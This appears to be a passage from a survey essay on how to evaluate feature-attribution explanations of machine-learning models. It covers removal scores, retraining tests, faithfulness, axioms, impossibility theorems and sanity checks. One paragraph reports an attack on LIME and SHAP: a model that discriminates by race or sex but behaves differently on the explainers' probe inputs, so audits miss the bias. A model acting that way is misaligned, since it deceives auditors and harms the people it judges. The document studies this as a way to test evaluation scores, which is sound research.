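|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| Groups of features, with the weights that define Shapley values | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ |
| All three features at once | Any numbers that sum to 1 | Any numbers that sum to 1 |

When the researcher removes one feature at a time, the best-scoring explanation of the OR model gives no feature any credit. If the researcher always removes all the features together, $(0, 0, 1)$ has a perfect infidelity of 0, even though it credits only the feature that neither model uses.

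Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of these results. For tiny changes to single features, the best attribution approaches the gradient. When each change moves the whole input to one reference, an attribution is best if its weights have the summation property after each is multiplied by the size of its feature's change. They saw this as an advantage because researchers could choose the changes they cared about and derive a matching method. For example, they proposed removing squares from images rather than a few scattered pixels, whose neighbours show most of the same information.

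Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, drew a less favourable conclusion from similar mathematics. If a score compares an attribution's predictions with the model's outputs on artificial inputs near $x$, the method that minimises that error wins by definition. That method is essentially LIME for one choice of artificial inputs and SHAP for another, so choosing the score also chooses the winner. A low infidelity still shows that the attribution predicts the effects of the chosen changes well, but not that those changes were the right ones to choose.

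*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency in one notation and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

The main objection to removal scores is that the altered inputs, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it or a sentence reduced to three words, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the model's score drops, the removal score doesn't show whether the model lost information it needed or responded unpredictably to a strange input.

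Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the toy models' training data, as two records of the same fact would be. The OR and AND models would then fit the data equally well, because their outputs differ only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. For the rationale $\{x_1\}$, comprehensiveness depends on the model's score at $(0,1,1)$ and sufficiency on its score at $(1,0,0)$. Neither input occurred in training, so the data did not determine whether $\{x_1\}$ would score 0 or 1. The rationale $\{x_1, x_2\}$ avoids this problem, because removing or keeping both features leaves them equal.

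Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting parameters and on the built-in tendencies of its design. Explanations and scores that rely on such inputs will also reflect these influences, which people don't expect from an account of why a model gave an answer.

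A model is defined for every input, so its response to a half-grey image is as much a fact about it as its response to a photograph. This may justify these scores for someone who wants to know how the model will behave when a camera lens is dirty, but not for a user who wants to know which features mattered in an ordinary photograph.

One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible values. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to represent an absent feature: replacing it with one fixed value, averaging the output over reference values drawn independently of the other features, or averaging over values that fit the features still present. The third option stays closest to real data, but it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. It can also make removal ineffective. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the only plausible value for a missing $x_1$ is the value of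 $x_2$, so removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing in either toy model.

### Retraining, filling in and training on gaps

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a more drastic solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR takes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, replaces them with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Flat patches are therefore familiar to the new network when it is tested. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image did not.

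They tried this on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a new network trained on images missing a random 90% of their pixels still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on whole images. Photographs must therefore contain a lot of redundant information. Many popular attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better than this random removal. The only methods that clearly beat it were two that combine many noisy heatmaps of the same image.

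The counter-objection is that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and was trained on data in which $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. An explanation that names only $x_1$ is accurate. But if researchers remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model will use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR will rate the explanation as worthless. ROAR measures how much information about the correct answers is unique to the named features, which is a property of the data. For a related reason, Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

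*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another flaw, which is that the shape of the area removed from an image can reveal its class. If a heatmap traces a bird precisely, filling those pixels with one colour leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. A retrained network can learn to recognise silhouettes and keep its accuracy, so the attribution method scores poorly even though it located the bird correctly.

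Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the gap hard for the network to detect. ROAD needs no retraining, which reduced computation by up to 99%. Its rankings were also more consistent between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. But making gaps harder to detect often makes the removal less complete, because pixels filled in from their surroundings may preserve some of the information the test is meant to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues had rejected blurring for deletion for this reason.

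Hase and colleagues instead change the original training. They include copies of the training texts with random words masked, so that the model learns to handle gaps before it is explained. Unlike ROAR, this requires only one model, which can be both the one explained and the one people use. They compared several ways of finding important words, including LIME and other established methods, on six text datasets. Only a local search they had designed consistently beat random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best.

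Training on masked inputs can change what the model learns. In the data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the input $(1,0,0)$ can now occur, but only as a masked copy of an example in which both were 1. The model will therefore learn to give both this input and $(0,1,1)$ a score of 1. Its behaviour on these inputs is no longer accidental, but masking has taught it to treat the features as substitutes. An auditor who receives a finished model also cannot use this approach.

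### Comparing real cases only

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs entirely. Their score, AXE, starts from the idea that the features an explanation names should be enough to predict the model's output. For an input $x$ and the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest, it works as follows:

1. Look through the real dataset for the $k$ cases most similar to $x$, comparing only those $n$ features.
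2. Take the model's outputs for these cases and use the majority as a prediction.
3. Check whether the prediction equals the model's actual output for $x$.

The score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right. Every output in the calculation belongs to a real case, so AXE avoids artificial inputs.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used an attack on LIME and SHAP. The attack produces a model that decides by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so both methods attribute its decisions to a different feature. Rawal and colleagues then wrote correct explanations that named the protected attribute and false ones that named the other feature. In ten variations on lending and crime data, AXE always gave the correct explanations a higher average score.

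Two removal scores did worse. One measures how much the output changes when a researcher disturbs the features that an explanation marks as important, and it failed in three of the ten cases. The other measures the change when the researcher disturbs the features marked as unimportant, and it failed in seven. On one model built from German credit data, for example, disturbing the important feature gave 0.148 for the false explanation and 0.032 for the correct one, while AXE gave 0.68 for the false explanation and 1.00 for the correct one. The attack was designed to deceive explanation methods, but it also misled scores that relied on the same sort of artificial inputs.

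AXE also has a weakness, because a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data and the model uses only $x_1$, AXE gives an explanation that names $x_2$ the same perfect score as one that names $x_1$. In a case like Rudin's re-arrest example, AXE could give a high score to an explanation that wrongly names race.

When two features always agree in real cases, no score based only on those cases can show which one the model uses. Only an artificial input that separates the features can do that. ROAR has the same limit. A user who wants to predict the model's decisions on ordinary cases can therefore rely on a score like AXE, but someone who wants to know which feature the model uses has to accept some unfamiliar inputs.

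### When methods optimise the score

Some recent methods are trained to do well on these scores. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce heatmaps with good insertion and deletion curves. They measured success by the insertion score minus the deletion score, averaged over 1,000 images for each of four classifiers. Ra-NEM reached 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM also took a few milliseconds per image, while RISE took almost 13 seconds. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher, so training a method on a score does not guarantee that it will do best on that score.

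They also checked how much the result depends on the replacement for missing pixels. On one of the classifiers, called ConvNeXt, the insertion score minus the deletion score was:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference image to the real one. The three methods rank in the same order in every row of the table, but the gaps between them vary. Ra-NEM leads RISE by 0.199 when zeros replace the pixels and by 0.063 when blur does, which makes its lead about two thirds smaller with blur. Ra-NEM keeps its lead across all three replacements, but Møller and colleagues had also used them to train it, so a new replacement would be a harder test.

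Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, built a similar system called AHA. They warn that optimising the scores pixel by pixel would allow AHA to find fine patterns of deletion that disrupt the classifier without removing anything meaningful. They therefore train it on larger squares of varying size and penalise isolated peaks in the heatmap. These precautions are sensible, and the need for them shows that a heatmap can get a high score for the wrong reason.

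AHA can also adjust itself to the image it is explaining. On one classifier, three rounds of adjustment raised its insertion score minus its deletion score from 0.473 to 0.527. The gain shows that the classifier's output on partly deleted images falls and rises more steeply when pixels are deleted and inserted in the new order. To conclude that the new heatmap also better describes how the classifier handled the intact image, a researcher must assume that the steeper curve comes from meaningful regions and not from peculiar patterns of gaps.

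A comparison by Schinagl and colleagues shows that success on the optimised scores may not carry over to others. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), an earlier method, searches for the best insertion and deletion scores separately for each image. On the same classifier, its insertion score of 0.611 was among the best in the comparison. Schinagl and colleagues then used each heatmap to dim the parts of the image it rated unimportant, and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. The average loss was 49% with MDA's heatmaps, 16% with AHA's, and 11% with those of TIS, a method that tests random parts of an image. A likely reason for MDA's larger loss is that insertion and deletion depend only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels, whereas dimming also depends on the values it gives them.

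Even a real improvement in scores may not come from the part of a method its designers intended. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined methods that replace the straight line in Integrated Gradients with a curved path from an image-generating model. One method used a guide trained to predict the method's test score. When its designers switched the guide off, the method kept 96–99% of its best result. Kavak and Wachinger then dropped the image generator and used random noise instead of a black image as the reference. This matched or beat the curved paths in all six combinations of dataset and classifier they tried.

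A method trained on one score needs to be tested in other ways. Schinagl and colleagues evaluated AHA on scores it had not optimised, including ROAD, and its advantage remained. But ROAD also depends on altered images, so it could share some of the training score's errors. A more independent test would use a model built to rely on its inputs in a known way.

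## Descriptive accuracy and why it is hard to define formally

When two scores rank the same explanations differently, choosing between them requires some idea of what a correct explanation has to get right. Removal scores rely on such an idea, but it isn't explicit in their formulas. In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to state in general terms what an explanation has to get right.

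### Two places where error can enter

Murdoch and colleagues call their framework PDR, after its three criteria for choosing an interpretation: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem that interests them. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician might each want a different interpretation of the same genomics model, but their interpretations should be consistent with each other.

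When researchers fit a model to data, the model may approximate the real relationships poorly, which lowers predictive accuracy. When they then apply an interpretation method, the method may misrepresent what the model learned, which lowers descriptive accuracy. Either error can lead to a wrong conclusion about the world, so Murdoch and colleagues recommend checking the conclusion with a further experiment if either accuracy is low.

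In their preprint, Murdoch and colleagues describe a legal dispute in which experts disagreed about which model to fit. Students for Fair Admissions had sued Harvard University over its use of race in admissions, and the evidence included regression models, which give each feature a readable weight. In a model by Harvard's own Office of Institutional Research, being Asian and not from a low-income family had a weight of −0.418, which suggested that it lowered an applicant's chances. When an expert for Harvard accounted for certain other variables, the effect of race on Asian applicants was no longer statistically significant. Descriptive accuracy was hardly in doubt, because anyone can read such weights. Murdoch and colleagues considered the analyses on both sides flawed, because a significant weight shows at best an association, not a cause.

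Researchers can measure predictive accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with recorded outcomes that it did not see in training. They have no similar record of what the model learned. Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy is "generally very challenging to measure or quantify", and criticise the usual fallback of showing a few cherry-picked interpretations that look reasonable. A handful of examples doesn't show how a method performs on the rest of the dataset. Such evidence is also unfalsifiable, since researchers can leave out any examples that look wrong. Murdoch and colleagues see more promise in simulation studies, which train a model on data from a known rule, but call these only a partial solution.

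### Taking the definition apart

The published definition of descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships learned" by models. The definition applies to methods as a whole, but a method that is accurate for most inputs can still be wrong about the one patient or defendant whose case matters. The phrase "relationships learned" is even harder to define.

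The OR model, for example, scores $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and ignores $x_3$. It is true that $x_1$ affects the score, that it does so only when $x_2$ is 0, and that switching $x_1$ on raises the score by 0.5 on average if $x_2$ is 0 half the time. These statements reveal different amounts about the model. The definition provides no way to compare a short interpretation that is right about very little with a longer one that covers more but contains some mistakes.

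Accuracy also depends on which inputs count. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal in every training example, and someone describes the OR model as returning $x_1$. This description is 100% accurate on inputs that resemble the training data. But three yes-or-no features allow eight inputs, and the description fails on the two where $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, so it is 75% accurate across all possible inputs.

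A further choice is between a model's behaviour and its internal computation. Here are two programs that take the same three features:

1. The short program returns 1 if $x_1$ is 1, and otherwise returns $x_2$.
2. The branching program reads $x_3$ first. If $x_3$ is 1, it returns $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. If $x_3$ is 0, it returns $1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that the branching program's two formulas are equal, so both programs always give the same score as the OR model. Experiments that only supply inputs and read outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two programs. They have the same Shapley values, and any given explanation gets the same removal scores for both. But the statement "the program does not use $x_3$" is true of the short program's computation and false of the branching program's.

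Whether this difference matters depends on what the interpretation is for. A loan applicant who wants to predict the program's decisions can ignore it. An engineer who edits the first of the branching program's formulas needs to know that the change will affect only people whose $x_3$ is 1. If the law forbade a bank to consult $x_3$, only the branching program would violate it.

### Faithfulness and the assumptions behind its tests

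Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. This seems to refer more to the model's computation than to its behaviour, whereas the "relationships" in the definition of descriptive accuracy could refer to either. Faithfulness and descriptive accuracy are near-synonyms, but they may not always agree.

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue that researchers must stop confusing faithfulness with plausibility. A text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing ensures that those reasons reflect how the model being explained works. If a judge believes such an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the result may be worse than having no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also reject tests that compare explanations with answers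 written by people. Those answers reflect what the model should have done, but researchers also need to explain its mistakes.

They are equally wary of judging faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation. In their hypothetical example, a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more often when it is right and so perform better, even though the heatmap contains no information about the model's reasoning.

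These objections apply to some later work on descriptive accuracy. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) test each interpretation method they present in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* with what they call a reality check. One method, contextual decomposition, scores words and phrases by their contribution to a network's output. For a network that classifies film reviews, the top positive phrases included "amazing accomplishment" and the top negative ones "bleak and desperate". Singh and colleagues take this as additional evidence that the method captures meaningful phrases. The phrases came from a whole validation set, which makes them better evidence than a few chosen examples. But the check still favors lists that look plausible, and an accurate list would look odd if the network had learned something odd.

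In another check, 11 people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two networks. On photographs, only one of the four methods helped them do better than guessing. That method's explanations therefore carried some information about the networks, but Jacovi and Goldberg's heatmap example shows that unfaithful explanations could do so too.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition behind the tests that researchers were using. They did find three assumptions, and the small programs already described violate all of them:

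| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | A method fails if it explains two models differently although they always agree | The short and the branching program always agree but compute their scores differently |
| Prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | A method fails if its explanations differ for similar inputs with similar outputs | Deleting "nice" from the example film review lowers the score only from 0.7 to 0.6, but a different rule now produces it |
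| Linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent | An explanation fails if removing the parts it names does not change the output | In the AND model, $x_1$ contributes only when $x_2$ is present |

The model assumption can penalise a correct explanation. A method that inspected both programs would show that only one of them reads $x_3$, and under the model assumption that difference would count as proof that the method is unfaithful. The same assumption underlies the more common practice of scoring a simple model by how often it reproduces a complex model's decisions.

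Researchers have mostly used the assumptions to prove methods unfaithful by finding one case where an assumption fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because, like Rudin, they expect every interpretation to be wrong somewhere. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want faithfulness measured in degrees, so that researchers can decide when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for rating film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for one group of similar inputs even if it fails on others.

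The case for measuring faithfulness by degree is strong, because a yes-or-no test that every method fails can't help anyone choose between methods. But measuring by degree requires a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave its design to others. Anyone who designs one has to decide which inputs count, how serious each error is, and whether to grade behaviour or computation. Shanklin and colleagues later proposed a common notation for several scores, but it also leaves these choices open.

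### Axioms in place of measurement

Axioms seem to offer a way around the problem. Researchers write down properties that every correct attribution should have and prove that a method has them, so they don't have to measure anything. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give formal versions of the best-known properties. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the summation property and linearity are:

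$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(x, f) = f(x) - f(x') \qquad\qquad \phi(x, f + \lambda g) = \phi(x, f) + \lambda\,\phi(x, g)$$

Linearity means that if two models $f$ and $g$ are combined into $f + \lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is a number, the combined model's attributions are those of $f$ plus $\lambda$ times those of $g$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

An absurd method that gives the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$ to the first feature and zero to all the others also satisfies the first two axioms. A third axiom, sensitivity, rules this method out by requiring an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Even the three axioms don't determine how to share credit for an interaction. For the AND model at $(1,1,1)$, with $(0,0,0)$ as the reference, SHAP's attribution is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. A method that always switches the features on in the order $x_1, x_2,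 x_3$ also satisfies the three axioms, but its attribution is $(0, 1, 0)$.

Making the axioms stricter can lead to contradictions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau point out that the summation property cannot hold without a fixed reference. For example, the AND model's output at $(1,1,1)$ differs by 1 from its output at $(0,0,0)$ but by 0 from its output at $(1,1,0)$, and the same attributions can't add up to both numbers.

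Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found a contradiction between three requirements for rankings of features: a ranking should match the model, stay the same when researchers retrain the model, and put every feature in order. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models rank them in opposite orders. Any ranking that stays the same for both models has to misrepresent one of them. Giving up the third requirement avoids the contradiction, because the ranking can then declare a tie. A proof-checking program confirmed the four-line argument.

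Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. They first choose attributions for very simple models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Since any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these box models, linearity determines its attribution. With one choice of attribution for the box models, each feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range.

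If the other features are equally often 0 and 1, this averaging gives $(1, 1, 0.75)$ for the OR model and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.25)$ for the AND model. Unlike SHAP, it distinguishes the two models, but it also gives credit to $x_3$, which neither model uses. Other choices for the boxes reproduce other known methods, so researchers who disagree about the right explanation of a model can disagree in the same way about the right explanation of a box.

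### Why attributions with good axioms can still mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some basic questions about a model, even attributions that satisfy axioms need not tell people anything reliable. A revised version of the paper appeared in *PNAS* in January 2024.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone who is testing a hypothesis. Suppose the reader wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output. The reader sees the attribution but not the model, and uses some rule to answer yes or no. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the output would rise, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the output would not rise. Both figures are for the worst case among all the models that the reader might face. Somebody who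 ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method has the summation property and linearity, no rule can do better:

$$\text{Sensitivity} + \text{Specificity} \le 1$$

The idea of the proof is visible in models with a single feature $x$ between 0 and 10. Let the reference be $x = 0$ and the input to explain be $x = 6$. The three models below consist of straight lines, and all of them score 0.6 at the input:

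| Model | Score at 0 | Between 0 and 6 | Just above 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Rises steadily to 0.6 | Rises | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | Rises to 0.8 at $x = 4$, then falls to 0.6 | Falls | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | Falls to 0.5 at $x = 5$, then rises to 0.6 | Rises | −0.4 |

With only one feature, the summation property requires the attribution to equal the score at 6 minus the score at 0. Models A and B therefore have the same attribution, although a small increase in $x$ raises one score and lowers the other. Let $h$ be the probability that the reader's rule returns yes for an attribution of 0.6. The rule's sensitivity is at most $h$ because of model A, and its specificity is at most $1 - h$ because of model B, so the two add up to at most 1. The attribution's sign does not help either, because model C has a negative attribution even though a small increase in $x$ raises its score.

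The summation property depends on the outputs at the input and the reference, but the reader wants to know how the model behaves around the input. A flexible model can behave in any way near the input and make up the difference elsewhere. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because the proof can add up functions of single features and track each one's attribution. The theorem therefore assumes continuous features, a reference that does not lie entirely near the input, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet the last condition.

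The theorem concerns what a reader can infer, in the worst case, from attributions that have both the summation property and linearity. A reader who knows that the model is a straight line can infer a great deal from them. Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is incorrect because SHAP has both.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how the situation changes between these extremes. For smooth models, any attribution method that satisfies the three axioms gives

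$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

The first term multiplies the model's slope in each feature by that feature's distance from the reference, and is the answer to the reader's question about small increases. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder has size at most $L_x d M / 2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures how sharply the model bends, and $L_x$ limits how much the attribution can change when the model changes a little.

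Model A is a straight line, so it has no remainder, and its attribution is its slope times the distance, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. For model B, the first term is −0.6, and the bend at $x = 4$ adds a remainder of 1.2. Rounding off the corner to make the model smooth would not change these numbers. Attributions are therefore a good guide to local behaviour when a model is nearly straight between the reference and the input, but a reader who sees only the attributions can't check whether it is.

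The OR and AND models illustrate the same problem, although the theorem doesn't cover them because their features can only be 0 or 1. Removing $x_1$ lowers only the AND model's score, but the two models have identical attributions at $(1,1,1)$, so any rule based only on the attribution must give the same answer for both. A rule that always answers that removing $x_1$ lowers the score has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

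Bilodeau and colleagues also tested their result experimentally, because the models in a worst-case proof might be so contrived that no real network resembles them. They found that the result also applies to neural networks on real data, though such experiments can't show how common the problem is in general.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to find out. On a poster about the work, they write that understanding a model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". Their examples are how income affects a predicted probability of loan default, and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. They proved that simple repeated queries can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients once the task is clear.

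In the one-feature example, a single extra run at $x = 6.1$ is enough to distinguish model B, which scores 0.59, from models A and C, which both score 0.61. One run with $x_1$ set to 0 is also enough to tell the toy models apart.

Stating the task also exposes ambiguities that an attribution can hide. Murdoch and colleagues mention a report on a man called "Mr. Z", whom a classifier rated as likely to be arrested. Because race had the highest importance score, they concluded that the classifier was discriminating by race. Changing the race entry in his record and rerunning the classifier would show whether the entry itself affects the prediction, but not whether the classifier also disadvantages him through features that correlate with race, such as his address. To find that out, an auditor would need to change those features too, or compare the classifier's predictions for real people of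 different races.

Direct queries also have limits. Testing ten values of each feature in every combination takes 100,000 runs for five features and ten billion for ten. The model might behave differently between the tested values, so an auditor must make some assumption about how abruptly its output can change before drawing conclusions about them. Many queries use artificial inputs, which cause the same difficulty here as they do for removal scores. Queries also reveal only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish the short program from the branching one.

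The recommendation also changes what descriptive accuracy can mean. In the PDR framework, relevancy depends on the audience, while descriptive accuracy is supposed to be an objective relation between an interpretation and a model. Bilodeau and colleagues' result suggests that researchers need to know the audience's question before they can judge accuracy. Once they know the question, they can still judge accuracy objectively, because the answer is a fact about the model. For example, whether model B's score falls when $x$ rises slightly above 6 does not depend on who asks.

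### Descriptive accuracy as the first of several requirements

Yu, one of the five scientists behind the PDR framework, later returned to the subject with a colleague. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST, which grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence:

1. The method meets the three PDR criteria for a particular task, including descriptive accuracy.
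2. Independent experts can review its results efficiently, in a form that suits their field.
3. Its results stay stable under small changes and mean the same thing to everyone involved.
4. It works on dozens of varied tasks, including controlled ones where researchers know the right answer.
5. It suggests new experiments or interventions, and their results confirm what it suggested.

Sanchez and Yu require a method's outputs to reflect a system's "internal decision-making logic", which commits them to computation more clearly than the 2019 definition did. They don't specify how to measure this, and grade each tier as robust, partial or unaddressed. Their grades for four methods are:

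| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative random forests (iRF) | Robust | Partial | Robust | Partial | Robust |
| Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
| Spectral Explainer (SPEX) | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial | Unaddressed |
| Generative causal testing (GCT) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |

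The evidence for descriptive accuracy differs between methods. iRF trains many decision trees and looks for features that repeatedly occur on the same path through a tree, so its results come directly from the model's structure. SPEX hides parts of a language model's input and looks for combinations that affect the output. Sanchez and Yu regard SPEX's descriptive accuracy as verified because its faithfulness was 20% higher than that of methods that score features one at a time. But SPEX treats the language model as a black box, so its faithfulness score is evidence about the model's behaviour, while Sanchez and Yu define descriptive accuracy in terms of the model's internal logic.

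The grades are also not independent evidence that the framework works, because Yu helped develop all four methods, and Sanchez and Yu say that iRF inspired the framework's core principles.

Real-world experiments are the strongest evidence in TRUST, but they test the model and its interpretation together. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a version of iRF had suggested. This result would be unlikely if the model had learned nothing real or if the interpretation had misrepresented the model. A failed experiment would be harder to explain, because either the model or the interpretation could be wrong.

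GCT shows that a method can succeed on the fifth tier despite doubts about its descriptive accuracy. It takes a model that predicts how a brain region responds to language and collects the phrases with the strongest predicted responses. A language model then summarises these phrases as a hypothesis, for example that the region responds to descriptions of places, and writes a story to test it on people in a brain scanner. Sanchez and Yu warn that the summary may oversimplify the phrases or contain invented details. The scan tests only whether the hypothesis is true of the brain, so the hypothesis could pass even if it misdescribed the predictive model.

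## Tests in which part of the right answer is known

To check whether an interpretation describes a model correctly, researchers need a model they already know something about. They can scramble a model to remove what it learned, or control the training data so tightly that only certain features can explain the model's success. Either way, they know only part of the right answer, but that can be enough to prove an explanation wrong.

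### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so if a method produces nearly the same heatmap for it as for a trained network, the heatmap cannot depend much on what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two randomisation checks on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight check replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the heatmap after each step with the original. The label check trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new images, because those labels have no connection with what the images show. If a network trained on CT scans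 with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the heatmaps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM highlights the areas where the network's last image-processing layer responds to patterns that raise the class score. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed. In the weight check, the heatmaps of both failing methods stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

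Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. A linear model with four pixels shows why the outline remained. Suppose the pixel values are $(0, 0, 5, 5)$, where 0 is black. With weights $(2, -1, 3, 1)$, gradient × input gives $(0, 0, 15, 5)$, and with random weights $(-3, 2, -2, 4)$ it gives $(0, 0, -10, 20)$. The black pixels get 0 in both cases, so a heatmap that ignores signs shows a bright shape in the same place.

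### What the randomisation checks can prove

A faithful method must pass both checks, but a method can pass them and still be wrong. Suppose a method reports the weights of the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ in reverse order, as $(w_2, w_1)$. It passes because its output changes whenever the weights change, but it assigns each feature the other's weight.

A pass shows only that the heatmaps depend on the parameters, but some researchers conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling a network's parameters changed its heatmaps a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Researchers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP, the method that did best in Samek and colleagues' removal tests. LRP had left the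 bird's outline visible after several blocks of scrambling, and the modified version removed much of it.

A failure can also be ambiguous, because Integrated Gradients can pass or fail depending on whether the comparison accounts for signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. In its image tests, every method that doesn't modify the gradient calculation responded to scrambling.

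Two networks with the same design may also respond to some of the same things before training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient depends on which results around it are positive. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even the correct gradients of this untrained network trace edges. Some similarity between heatmaps is therefore legitimate, and a failure is most convincing when a heatmap hardly changes.

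A test on an intact network supports the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. Kavak and Wachinger used each of 15 methods to explain the score for the correct class and then for a randomly chosen other class in the same image. On a scale where 1 means identical heatmaps, the similarity was 0.98 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.9999 for Deconvolution, a related older method. The lowest similarity was 0.40, for a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several random-noise references. Although the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution barely changed with the class, their highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in about 80% of images, so they would look convincing to most people.

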